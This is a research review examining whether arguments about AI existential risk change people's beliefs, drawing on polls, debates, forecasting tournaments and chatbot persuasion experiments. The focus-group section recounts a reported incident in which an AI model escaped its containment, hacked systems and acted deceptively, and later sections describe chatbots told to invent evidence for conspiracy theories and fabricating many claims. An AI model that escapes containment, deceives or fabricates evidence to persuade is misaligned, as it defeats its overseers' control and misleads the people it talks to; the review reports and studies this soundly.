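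However, all six of their experiments compared different messages or question wordings. Asking people twice improves that comparison but can't replace it. To estimate the effect of a real argument, Grace and Young would have to subtract whatever change the music argument produced. They would also need many more people. Jordan and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that reliably detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations takes 200 to 600 participants when researchers ask twice. Detecting an effect half that size, which is typical of Coppock's political messages, takes four times as many, or 800 to 2,400, just to compare one argument with one control.

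### Finding an argument compelling without being moved by it

Arguments that people rated as more compelling tended to raise p(doom) more, but the link was weak. All eleven arguments had average ratings between 2 and 3 out of 5, which left little room for differences between them.

Some answers were very hard to understand. One participant rated an argument 4 out of 5 and then lowered their p(doom) from 26% to 0%, explaining that some people expect AI to turn out badly but most expect it to be good. This person seems to have relied on what others believe, which is more like a group cue than a reason. Grace had the impression that these combinations were more common in the first round than in the fourth, and wondered whether the counterarguments were responsible.

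When a page contains both an argument and objections to it, "How compelling did you find this argument?" could refer to either the case for danger or the whole page. A participant who found the objections excellent might therefore answer 4 and lower their p(doom) without contradiction. Guess and Coppock found a similar problem with evidence about capital punishment, as people's reports of how far it had moved them were a poor measure of its effect.

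### Polls that used only warnings

Two earlier polls found much larger rises. *Paper Summary* (Otto, 2023) describes a study for the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that tries to make the public more aware of such risks. The study surveyed 500 Americans and Dutch people in December 2022, in ten groups of 50. Each group read or watched a different news item about the danger from AI. The average estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%.

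The follow-up, the Existential Risk Observatory's *AI x risk in the news*, reports results for seven more items shown to 350 Americans in April 2023. All seven raised the average estimate by about 4 to 11 percentage points, and average concern rose by 0.7 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 10.

These rises are several times the 1.3 points that Grace and Young found. The news items were probably more vivid than a summary in a few numbered lines, and some featured famous people such as Stephen Hawking. The participants also started lower, and many in the first poll may not have heard the argument before. Only about 7% of them named AI among three possible causes of extinction before reading the news items, compared with 12% in the second poll. Neither poll showed anyone a rebuttal or had a control group, so it is unclear how much people's answers would have risen after an article on another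 AI topic, such as music.

One of the main measures in the first poll also hid decreases in participants' estimates. It counted participants as more aware if their estimate rose, and as unaffected if it stayed the same or fell. Applied to the main AI Impacts round, this measure would count 20% of people as persuaded and include the 15% whose estimates fell among the unaffected.

One comparison in the follow-up bears on whether readers respond to content. Two of the items were *Time* articles warning about AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky's raised the average estimate by 11 points, and one by Otto Barten and Roman Yampolskiy raised it by about 4. If readers responded only to the side an article took or to the magazine's reputation, both groups should have moved about equally. But with 50 readers each, the gap could be chance. If individual changes typically varied by 20 points, which is only a guess,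 the margin of error on the gap would be about 8 points. Longer articles also tended to raise awareness more. They may have contained more reasons, or, as Mutz feared, length may persuade people by itself.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) applies the same before-and-after design to a talk at Harvard.

### Experts who rated objections

Unlike these polls, Field's survey of AI experts used random assignment, but far fewer people took part. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and about a tenth responded.

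Field used a language model to extract common objections to worrying about AI, along with counterarguments, from 42 interviews with AI experts. He turned the main ones into the nine survey statements that experts rated before and after reading. One was "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". Nobody read a case against worrying, so the survey can't show whether rebuttals persuade experts as much as warnings do.

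The experts' initial views differed by much more than a short text was likely to change them. On a scale from 1 to 5 for agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated, AI safety researchers averaged 1.57 and people in industry averaged 3.57. That two-point gap is about seven times the largest effect Hoes and Gilardi found on a five-point scale.

Field suggests that some of this disagreement comes from unfamiliarity with the ideas behind the warnings. About 63% of the experts had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or had heard only the name. The term refers to the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same means, such as staying switched on. Among experts who knew a fair amount about "scalable oversight" (supervising AI systems more capable than people), 15% agreed that we can always turn AIs off, compared with 41% of the rest.

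If experts doubt catastrophic risks because they are unfamiliar with the arguments, then they do respond to content but haven't seen enough of it. But worry may instead lead to familiarity, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about these ideas, and the sample included safety researchers, who read about them for work. The relationship is also weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated, which accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that belief.

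Field also asked respondents how plausible and convincing the passages were. They rated Russell's summary highest, but their ratings of the nine statements did not shift detectably more after reading it than after reading the others. The AI Impacts poll similarly found a weak link between how compelling respondents found an argument and their p(doom).

The *Wired* article served much the same purpose as the music argument. Field told all participants that they were about to read a passage about AI safety, so the article had the same label as the warnings. Field reports that the article and Aschenbrenner's scenario drew similar responses, but the groups were too small to show that the two were equally persuasive.

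## Live events, focus groups and long debates

Most people in the polls and experiments so far spent a few minutes on one text and had nobody to argue with about it. People in talks, focus groups and debates get more time and more reasons, and sometimes hear an objection and the answer to it. None of the studies below randomly assigned what people heard, but they include people who already knew the arguments well and sceptics who spent weeks on them.

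### An evening at Harvard

On March 11, 2026, about 180 people came to a public event at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares on the danger of superintelligent AI. Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, presented the book's argument for 13 minutes. Greg Kestin of Harvard's physics department then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments collected beforehand from colleagues and people in AI safety. One was that language models may be better placed than earlier kinds of AI to interpret human goals because they learn from human data. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

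In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares matched the anonymous answers of 89 people who took a survey both before and after the event. Each person answered a version of the p(doom) question by choosing one of seven ranges. The mean, calculated from the midpoint of each range, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. After the event, 33% of people chose a higher range, 7% chose a lower one and the rest gave the same answer.

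That rise is about five times the 1.3-point rise in the main round of the AI Impacts poll. The different starting points explain little of the gap. Going from 50.5% to 56.9% multiplies the odds by about 1.3, which would still take someone from 24%, the AI Impacts average, to 29%.

The audience became more worried despite hearing objections, whereas the first AI Impacts round, which also included objections, had the opposite result. One difference is that Soares was there to reply, much as a commenter on the AI Impacts blog had proposed. But the event also favored Soares, who opened with an uninterrupted talk and then faced a moderator relaying objections rather than an opponent defending the other side. People who simply went along with the event's slant would also have become more worried.

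The study had no comparison group that attended a talk on something else, and one of the two researchers was measuring the effect of his own talk. The audience had chosen to attend an event with an alarming title, and their median answer was already in the 40–60% range before the event began. Another 40 people answered only the first survey. If people Soares failed to persuade were more likely to skip the second, the true rise was smaller than measured.

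The question also asked people to assume that companies would develop AI largely unimpeded. Someone who expects governments to step in could give a high answer here and still have a much lower p(doom).

### Familiarity as a limit on persuasion

People's initial estimates did not significantly predict who changed their estimates. We would expect this under parallel persuasion, but 89 people are too few to show that the event affected everyone equally. How much people had already heard about the arguments was a much better predictor.

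| Familiarity before the event | People | Moved up | Moved down | Mean change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

(The remaining person had heard nothing about the arguments.)

Familiarity was not significantly related to people's estimates before the event, so greater initial worry is unlikely to explain why the more familiar groups moved less. After the event, people who had known less gave higher estimates than those who had known more.

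This is some of the better evidence outside the randomized experiments that people respond to what arguments say. Everyone attended the same event, with the same slant. People who just follow the speaker's direction should move toward the speaker's side however often they have heard the case before, while people who respond to reasons should move mainly when the reasons are new to them. The weak response of policy professionals to the op-ed on veterans' health care was a similar hint.

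Another possible explanation is that people who have read a lot about a subject hold firmer opinions, which could make them resist bad arguments as well as familiar ones. Kestin and Soares asked people how confident they were, so they could check this by comparing people who started out equally confident but had heard different amounts about the subject.

A more awkward problem is that they asked about familiarity only after the event. People who had heard several surprising points might well decide that they had known only "a little" before, while people who had heard nothing surprising might remember knowing a great deal. In that case, being persuaded would lower people's familiarity ratings, and the table would exaggerate how much familiarity protects people from persuasion.

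The last row is the weakest evidence. Two of the ten self-described experts moved down, and the average of −4 is what we would get if each had dropped by a single 20-point range. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts were better able to appreciate objections such as the one about language models. This is possible, but two people who were equally likely to move up or down would both move down a quarter of the time.

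### A real incident in place of famous names

Everyone at Harvard heard the same case, but focus groups in the summer of 2026 came closer to testing different reasons for the same side. Engagious, a firm that tests messages for trade associations, companies and foundations, held two rounds of online "dial tests", in which participants rate a script moment by moment as they listen. It ran separate groups for conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. Engagious does not name a client, but it wrote up the results as advice on winning support for AI safety rules, so whoever paid for the work probably favors such rules.

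In the July round, Engagious used a script that gave warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run leading AI companies, as the reason to worry about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not. For the August round, Engagious replaced the warnings with an account of that summer's break-in at Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. In the account, an OpenAI model escaped the closed-off environment meant to contain it, hacked others and acted deceptively. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious reported that the change had a "sizable persuasive effect" and that catastrophe no longer seemed like an implausible scare story.

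Both scripts warned of danger from AI, so people who noticed only which side a script took should have responded about equally to each. They seem to have given more weight to an actual event than to the opinions of executives. This is sensible, because the break-in bears directly on whether developers can keep AI systems under control, while an executive's warning is informative only if the executive knows the risk and is candid about it. The argument from expert opinion also did worst in the AI Impacts poll.

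However, Engagious gives no ratings or group sizes, and it changed more than one thing between rounds. It dropped a claim that AI makes people dumber, which participants did not believe about themselves, and used a claim that AI is dehumanizing, which scored much better. In the new script, Engagious also acknowledged that the danger sounds like science fiction. Either change might have made people more receptive to the rest of the script.

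The executives' names could have worked as group cues, too. If conservatives disliked the executives, anything Engagious used instead would have had an advantage. The story may also have frightened participants for reasons that had little to do with its value as evidence, since they responded by bringing up *Terminator*, *2001: A Space Odyssey* and episodes of *Star Trek*. Pictures of film robots may have had a similar effect in Bingaman and colleagues' experiment.

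People can also dispute what the incident shows. In *The Halitosis of Our Times*, published by Reboot Democracy that September, Anirudh Dinesh argues that no rogue AI escaped and that a chain of poor human decisions caused the incident. A useful third round would have given some groups this reply as well. If participants were following the reasoning, an account that blamed people should have undone part of the effect on their fear of AI acting alone, and perhaps much less of the effect on their support for regulating the companies.

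Participants found the opposing "techno-optimistic" script weak, and doubted its promises that AI would solve its own energy problem and make an "infinitely patient tutor" for children. This counts against the idea that people agree with whatever they have just heard. But Engagious had improved the safety script after a first round, while the optimistic script was full of arguments that Engagious itself calls weak. Ratings were also a poor guide to persuasion in the AI Impacts poll.

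In the first round, participants supported all six policies that Engagious proposed whether or not they worried about AI catastrophe, so support for regulation would have been a poor measure of belief in the risk.

### What the Munk Debate vote hides

Unlike the Harvard event and the focus groups, a formal debate gives both sides equal standing. On June 22, 2023, the Canadian series Munk Debates held a debate on the resolution that "AI research and development poses an existential threat." The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark argued for it. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, and the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell argued against. The share of the audience voting for the resolution fell from 67% before the debate to 64% afterwards. The results page, Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023), records this as a three-point win for the opponents.

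A few days later, Munk Debates (2023) announced that "only 3 percent" of the audience had changed their opinions, but 3% was the net shift. If the same people voted both times, the same result could have come from 3% switching from yes to no and nobody switching the other way, or from 20% switching to no and 17% to yes. At most, 69% could have changed sides, if every original opponent became a supporter and 36% of the audience went the other way. At Harvard, where the researchers matched each person's two answers, the net movement was 26% of the audience, but 39% had moved.

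A yes-or-no vote also misses anyone who becomes more or less sure without changing sides. One commenter on a post about the debate thought LeCun and Mitchell had the best points but moved toward Bengio, mostly because LeCun and Mitchell "only made points I already knew and agreed with". This person responded to the arguments that were new to them, much as the Harvard results would suggest, but could have voted the same way before and after the debate.

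It isn't clear that anybody changed sides. *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* (von Wendt, 2023) explains that the voting system apparently broke down at the end, so the organizers collected the final votes by email, and nobody outside the organizing team knows how many people replied. The share in favor was first reported as 61% and only later as 64%. If everyone had kept their original opinion, but 50% of supporters and 57% of opponents had answered the email, the share in favor would still have fallen from 67% to 64%.

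Von Wendt, who agreed with Bengio and Tegmark, suspects that they lost ground, but his explanation doesn't fit well with the Harvard results. He thinks Mitchell relied on points that nearly everyone knows, such as that people have always feared new technology, while the case for danger was hard to follow for anyone hearing it for the first time. A familiar argument might therefore persuade less because people have already taken it into account, or more because they can follow it. The Munk vote is far too uncertain to help show which is right.

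### Eight weeks of argument

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a much longer debate in April and May 2023 among 22 people who strongly disagreed about AI. The 11 sceptics were nine "superforecasters", people with outstanding records at predicting events, and two experts in relevant fields. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and others who knew a lot about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project, recommended many of them.

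In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024), the sceptics began by reading a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky and other material on existential risk from AI. Both groups argued on an online forum for eight weeks. Every two weeks each participant also had a video call with someone from the other group, in which they summarized each other's views and looked for "cruxes", near-term events that would change their minds. In total, the median sceptic spent 80 hours and the median concerned participant spent 31.

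They estimated the chance that by 2100 AI would cause an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. This is narrower than p(doom) because it excludes cases where an AI takes control but leaves billions of people alive.

| Group | Median before | Median after | Mean before | Mean after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% |
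| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% |

Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, while the sceptics hardly changed theirs. Three of the six said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. One of them went from 60% to 30%, partly for that reason. Of the other three, one had learned more about how often other species died out after humans arose, one now thought an AI takeover without extinction more likely, and one did not explain. The sceptics may have caused very little of the fall, and we can't say how much without a comparison group that followed the news but skipped the debate.

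Five of the sceptics raised their estimates on reflection and four lowered them, which is how the group's median could rise while its mean fell.

An earlier, larger tournament had the same result. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report that specialists and superforecasters argued for four months, with incentives to share their best arguments, and that neither side materially changed the other's views.

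### Why the forecasters moved so little

Eighty hours of argument shifted views less than one page in a survey did, partly because the survey readers whose views shifted had usually read only one side. When the experiments on the minimum wage and on support for AI gave people both sides, the effects of the two roughly cancelled out. A long debate between two capable groups is more like those cases.

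Small changes are also easy to miss on this scale. A rise from 0.10% to 0.12% is only 0.02 percentage points, but it is an increase of a fifth, equivalent to a likelihood ratio of 1.2. The argument with a ratio of 1.5 in the earlier worked example would move someone from 0.10% to only 0.15%. To reach 20%, the median sceptic would need evidence with a ratio of about 250, or roughly fourteen independent arguments with a ratio of 1.5. Rosenberg and colleagues note that, by conservation of expected evidence, someone at 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of later being above 1%.

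This doesn't explain the concerned group, whose estimates could have fallen much further. A single rebuttal with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 would have lowered an estimate from 25% to 18%, which is more than the group's median fell in eight weeks.

Familiarity with the arguments probably explains more. The concerned participants worked on AI or knew it well, and must have met many of the objections before. The sceptics had already been through the earlier tournament, although some readers of its results, including Scott Alexander, doubted that the superforecasters had absorbed the case for danger. The second project was partly meant to test this. By the end, each group could list the other's best arguments much as the other group did, so the sceptics hadn't simply failed to understand. Rosenberg and colleagues allow that there may be a deeper kind of understanding that takes longer to reach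 than the ability to summarize.

The sceptics read essays chosen to worry them, then spent weeks talking to worried people, and their average estimate went down. This is hard to reconcile with simple direction following, in which people move toward whatever view they are shown. If people did that, the sceptics' estimates should have risen a lot. But the researchers picked these sceptics for their strong views on this question, and most had a record of careful forecasting, so ordinary survey readers may behave quite differently.

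It is harder to tell whether the forecasters were responding to the content of the arguments. The two groups agreed on more than their headline forecasts suggest. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance, and the median concerned participant 88%, that AI would outperform people in nearly all economically relevant kinds of thinking by 2100. They disagreed about how long that would take, whether such systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it is to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. These disagreements came from different starting assumptions. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the view that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been fatal to less intelligent ones. An argument that relies on one of these assumptions gives someone who holds the other little reason to change their mind, even if they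 follow it closely.

The sceptics also distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps, which resembles Alexander's policy on ancient history. They were judging how much such arguments are worth rather than refusing to engage, and they said their views would shift if they saw real demonstrations, such as an independent evaluator finding that an AI system could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The focus groups likewise cared more about an actual break-in than about predictions of one.

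Even so, the participants' own forecasts implied that learning the answer to that question by 2030 would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant only from 22.7 points to about 21.5. For each group, another of the most informative cruxes was whether their own peers would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this crux was informative mainly because trusted colleagues would change their minds only if they had learned something important. Participants could also simply be deferring to their peers, and the forecasts don't show which explanation is right.

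## Experiments that vary the truth, strength or amount of information

The forecasters and the Harvard audience heard whatever arguments came up, so we can't tell how far different arguments for the same conclusion would have moved them. An experimenter can test this by varying a message's content while keeping its conclusion the same. People who respond only to the conclusion should then move equally far after every version. An experimenter can also keep the text the same and vary where people see it, which shows how much persuasion depends on something other than content.

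None of the experiments below used an argument about AI catastrophe. Their subjects are university exams, city planning, conspiracy theories, British politics and health.

### Strong and weak arguments for the same proposal

Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981), in *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*, played recordings to 145 students at the University of Missouri. Every recording had the same speaker, the same length and eight arguments that students should have to pass an exam in their main subject before graduating. The strong version relied on data, including a claim that such exams had reversed a decline in test scores at other universities. The weak version relied on opinions and anecdotes, including one about a friend of the author's who had taken such an exam and now had a prestigious academic job.

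Petty and colleagues told half of the students that the exam might start the following year, and the other half that it might start in ten years, long after they would have left. The researchers also attributed the recording either to a high school class or to a national commission chaired by a Princeton professor.

| Start date and source | Strong arguments | Weak arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Next year, commission | +0.64 | −0.38 |
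| Next year, high school class | +0.61 | −0.58 |
| In ten years, commission | +0.40 | +0.25 |
| In ten years, high school class | −0.12 | −0.64 |

(Figures are average attitudes toward the exam, in standard deviations. Another 18 students, who heard no recording, averaged −0.18.)

Among students who might have to take the exam, the strong arguments were more persuasive than the weak ones by 1.1 standard deviations, and the source made almost no difference. Among students who would be gone by then, the source made a difference of 0.7 standard deviations and the quality of the arguments about 0.3.

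The students with something at stake were clearly not just following the speaker's side. The weak arguments may even have moved them away from the proposal, as weak evidence sometimes did in the game with the sticks, though with about 18 students per group this drop could be chance. The students with nothing at stake seem more to have followed the speaker's side, but selectively. They leaned toward the commission's proposal whichever arguments they heard, but not toward the high school class's. This lean could also be chance.

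Students with nothing at stake recalled as many of the arguments as the others did, so they had taken the arguments in but had apparently put less effort into judging them. Checking whether people remember what they read, as the experiment with politicians' speeches on AI and jobs did, therefore doesn't show whether they weighed it.

Petty, Cacioppo and Schumann, in *Central and Peripheral Routes to Advertising Effectiveness*, found the same pattern with magazine advertisements. The quality of the arguments mattered more to students who had a reason to care about the product, while having sports stars rather than ordinary people as endorsers mattered more to students who did not.

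### What makes an argument strong

Petty and colleagues tested a larger set of arguments beforehand and chose as strong those that mostly prompted favorable thoughts. They chose as weak those that mostly prompted objections. A fallacious argument could therefore have counted as strong if it impressed the people who tested it. The experiment shows that arguments which impress one group of students will persuade another, if that group has a reason to pay attention, but these experiments can't show that people recognize sound reasoning.

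Hustinx, van Enschot and Hoeken point out in *Argument quality and persuasion in the Elaboration Likelihood Model* that the earlier research called arguments "strong" without separating how desirable a proposal's effects are from how probable they are. The claim about test scores might persuade students because higher scores would be very good, or because it gives them reason to expect higher scores. Hustinx and colleagues varied desirability and probability separately, and found that texts with more desirable effects were more persuasive.

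This distinction matters for AI because nearly everyone already agrees that human extinction would be terrible, so an argument meant to raise p(doom) has to work entirely by making extinction seem more likely. If the students in 1981 were responding mainly to how good the promised results sounded, their ability to tell strong arguments from weak ones would be little evidence of how people judge the four premises of the argument about competent agents.

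### Strong arguments against weak ones

Dennis Chong and James Druckman studied how people respond when they see both sides of an issue and one side is stronger. In *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* (2007), they gave adults and students different combinations of frames, which are messages that present one consideration as the most important part of an issue. The issues were how to manage a city's growth and whether to let an extremist group hold a rally. Some people saw only one side, some saw both, and some saw the same frame more than once.

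The strength of a frame mattered more than how often people saw it. Two strong frames on opposite sides tended to leave people in between, much as the opposing videos on the minimum wage did. When a strong frame was paired with an opposing weak one, people usually sided with the strong one, and in some cases they ended up further from the weak frame's side than if they had seen the strong frame alone.

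Content tracking predicts this when one side has the better case. Chong and Druckman also used people's judgments to decide which frames were strong, so their evidence concerns apparent strength. But it makes the "both" column of the Bayesian example more believable as a description of real people, because the balance between the two sides did not depend only on both being present.

### Falsehoods that work as well as truths

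In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested whether true conclusions are easier to argue for. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated its truth from 0 to 100. The researchers kept only people whose rating was between 25 and 75, which left everyone room to move in either direction. Each person then discussed the theory with a chatbot instructed to argue either for or against it. In all but the third experiment, the instructions also allowed the chatbot to invent evidence.

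In the first three experiments, fact-checking software classified 91% of the theories as false, so the chatbots that argued against them were nearly always arguing for the truth.

| Chatbot | Claims that were false when arguing for the theory | Change in belief after arguing for | Change in belief after arguing against |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | 27% | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| GPT-4o, standard | 23% | +11.9 | −12.9 |
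| GPT-4o, told to be accurate | 6% | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 41% | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Grok 4 | 82% | +20.9 | −18.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 89% | +16.1 | −25.3 |

In the first two experiments, the case for a conspiracy theory was about as persuasive as the case against it. This is one of the clearer examples of opposing messages persuading about equally, and it is uncomfortable because one side's claims were usually wrong and often lies. Participants in the first experiment rated the arguments for the theories as slightly stronger than the arguments against them (4.1 against 3.8 out of 5). Across all four experiments, political views were not reliably related to how much people changed their beliefs. People who trusted AI more changed their beliefs more, in both directions.

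The averages were similar, but in the first experiment 16% of the people who heard the case against their theory moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. Costello and colleagues suggest that the chatbot persuaded many people that a theory might have some merit, and a smaller number to more or less abandon one. Perhaps a single objection can sometimes refute a false theory, while its defenders can offer only suggestive details. Most of the studies of AI risk compare only averages, so they would miss such a difference.

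### What changed when the chatbot had to be accurate

The second and third rows of the table come closest to keeping the side argued the same and changing only the content of the arguments. Costello and colleagues used the same version of GPT-4o in both, but in the third experiment they told it to use only accurate and truthful arguments. The case for conspiracy theories lost about 60% of its effect, while the case against them was about as persuasive as before.

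Part of the drop occurred because the chatbot did not promote the theory in about 15% of the conversations in which it was supposed to. In these conversations, it often ended up arguing against the theory as it went through the facts, and belief fell by 14 points. In the rest, it argued for the theory, and the effect was 64% of the standard version's.

That 64% is the most informative number in the study for telling whether people track an argument's content or just follow its direction. People who just follow direction should have moved as far toward a theory when the chatbot used only true facts. The participants moved less, even though they were evidently bad at spotting falsehoods. A chatbot arguing for a false theory has less striking evidence to offer when it must be accurate, and people seem to have noticed that its case was weaker.

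There are other possible explanations. Costello and colleagues recruited participants for the two experiments separately instead of randomly assigning people to one version or the other, and participants in the third experiment were about eleven years younger on average. The age difference probably matters little, because age did not predict how much people changed their views. The instruction to be accurate may also have made the chatbot sound less confident, which could have weakened its effect even if the evidence stayed the same.

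Belief in the theories rose by 11.5 points even in the quarter of the second experiment's conversations where the chatbot's claims were most accurate. A chatbot can pick true facts that look suspicious and leave out the context, as Yudkowsky's clever arguer does with the box. People who fully allowed for this selection would have discounted the chatbot's case heavily. The participants apparently did not, although some may not have known that the chatbot had been instructed to argue one side.

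The lower rows of the table show that more lying doesn't necessarily persuade more. The share of Claude Opus 4.6's claims that were false was about half that of Grok 4's, yet it was at least as persuasive. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theories despite being instructed to promote them. Belief fell by 14 points in those conversations, so participants followed what the chatbot argued rather than the condition they were in.

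### Corrections

Everyone who had talked to a chatbot promoting a theory then read that the chatbot might have used false information, and talked to a second chatbot, which rebutted the false claims. In the first experiment, this lowered belief by 19 points, to 6 points below where it had started. One participant began 49% confident that the government uses "chemtrails" from aircraft to control behavior, rose to 99% after the first chatbot supplied invented evidence, and ended at 10%.

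The first round of the AI Impacts poll had a similar result. Learning that an advocate's evidence was fake could reasonably leave a reader believing the theory less than they did originally, rather than just returning them to their original view. The correction also revealed that a capable advocate had resorted to making things up, which is some reason to think that good evidence doesn't exist. It could also contain new reasons against the theory, such as an explanation of what aircraft trails are. A reader who only followed the direction of each message would have ended up lower as well, because the last message argued against the theory.

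The fourth experiment partly separates these explanations, because people who had heard the case *against* a theory also got a correction of any false claims the chatbot had made. Their belief in the theory stayed low, but it should have gone back up if people simply turned against whichever side had just been corrected. They may have understood that a false claim in a good case doesn't make the rest of the case wrong. The second chatbot could also have reminded them that the theory was false, which would have given people who just follow the direction of a message no reason to move back.

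### What people would post

Truth did have an advantage in what people were willing to share on social media. In Costello and colleagues' fourth experiment, participants wrote a post about their theory before and after the conversation and rated how likely they would be to share it. After hearing the case against a theory, the proportion who would probably share a post supporting it fell by 24 percentage points, and the proportion who would probably share one opposing it rose by 22. The case for a theory had much smaller effects. With Claude and Grok, the proportion who would probably share a supporting post rose by about 9 points, which narrowly missed statistical significance. With Gemini it rose by 4 points, which could easily be chance.

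The same conversations had moved private belief about equally in both directions, so people seem to apply a stricter standard to what they say in public. Costello and colleagues think people may be cautious about sharing something that could turn out to be false. But a conspiracy theory is also embarrassing to defend publicly, and the difference remained among participants whose beliefs had not moved toward the chatbot's side. So the advantage may come from an opinion being respectable rather than true. It is less obvious which side would benefit in the case of AI catastrophe, since someone could feel foolish for posting about human extinction or for dismissing warnings from well-known scientists.

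### Why chatbots that supply more facts persuade more

In a much larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) compared different ways of arguing for the same side. They had 76,977 British adults discuss one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models, and randomly gave each model one of eight sets of instructions on how to persuade. Models instructed only to be as persuasive as they could moved opinion by 8.3 percentage points, while those instructed to concentrate on facts and evidence moved it by 10.6 points, the most of the eight.

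Some strategies that psychologists recommend did worse than the simple instruction. These included reframing an issue to fit the listener's moral values, and "deep canvassing", in which a campaigner asks people about their experiences and listens to the answers. Telling the model about the person it was talking to added less than one point.

These differences are evidence against direction following, because the models argued for the same kinds of conclusions under every strategy. They also suggest that people were responding to checkable claims, since strategies that led a model to make more of them were generally more persuasive, by about 0.3 points for each extra claim.

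The claims also tended to become less accurate. When one version of GPT-4o had instructions to focus on information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other strategies. To test whether the falsehoods themselves persuaded people, the researchers told another model to use fabricated information. This did not make it more persuasive, but its share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points, so the experiment hardly tested the effect of lying. Comparing all the versions gives better evidence. Those with a larger share of inaccurate claims were no more persuasive, after the researchers adjusted for the total number of claims.

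This seems to conflict with the conspiracy experiments, in which a chatbot was much less persuasive when it had to tell the truth. The difference may be due to the topics. Plenty of true facts support either side of a question such as taxation, so inventing more adds little, but far fewer support the claim that the moon landing was faked.

### Debaters against a faster opponent

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested the role of information more directly in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, using 18,978 text conversations. In the main experiments, people rated their agreement with a position on British policy before and after talking to a human or an AI that argued for it. Some of the human persuaders were elite competitive debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the positions, spent about eight paid hours on research, and could win up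 to £1,000.

The AI moved people 4.6 percentage points further than the debaters did. The debaters then spent two four-hour sessions practicing against the AI and studying what it would have written in their place. This raised their effect only slightly, to 9.7 points, which was still 4.1 points less than the AI's.

The researchers then limited the AI to replies about as long as the debaters', written at about the same speed. Its replies had averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. With these limits, the AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

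The restriction also cut the number of checkable claims the AI made in each conversation from about 37 to about 12. Participants rated its arguments weaker and said they learned less. These ratings fell nearly twice as much as their ratings of how understood they felt. Across the 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that the AI was more persuasive than the human persuaders mainly because it could supply more information faster.

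The effect of each extra claim shrank quickly. With about 12 claims, the AI moved people by nearly 10 points. The next 25 claims added only about 4 points.

The number of claims also can't be the whole explanation. Coaching led the debaters to make about 1.6 more claims per conversation, an increase of 54%, which implies a total of between four and five. They tied with an AI that made about 12, so either their claims were better or something else they did made up for having fewer. Because the researchers restricted length, speed and number of claims together, we can't tell which restriction weakened the AI most.

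### Content or bulk

Hackenburg and colleagues list three reasons why making more claims might be more persuasive. Each claim might add a little, as in the Bayesian example. A longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that matters to a particular person. Or people might take the number of arguments as a sign of a good case, without judging any of them. Only the third is a shortcut that bypasses what the arguments say, and we can't tell from the experiments which explanation is right.

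Earlier research suggests that some people do use this shortcut. *Access to attitude relevant information in memory as a determinant of persuasion* (Wood, Kallgren and Priesler, 1985) describes an experiment by Petty and Cacioppo in which people who seemed to rely on simple rules agreed more with a message containing nine arguments than with one containing three. Wood and colleagues expected such readers to be swayed by length but not by quality, because judging quality, unlike noticing length, takes careful reading.

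Diana Mutz raised a stronger version of this worry in the discussion that Coppock and colleagues published. She pointed out that longer messages can persuade more while saying nothing new, then asked, "How much does the specific information actually matter?" When Hackenburg and colleagues analyzed the number of claims and the number of words together in the 2026 conversations, persuasion was more closely related to the number of claims. Padding would add words but not claims, so people were probably responding to more than length. They could still have been responding to how many claims they read without considering how good each one was.

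How long the effects lasted offers another hint, because psychologists have generally found that opinions formed with little thought fade faster than opinions formed carefully. If the AI had simply overwhelmed people with claims, its effect should have faded faster than that of the human persuaders. When the researchers asked people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, or 14% of its original size, and the humans' from 7.3 to 0.4, or 5%. There is no sign that the AI's effect faded faster, though the remaining effects are too small to establish that it lasted better.

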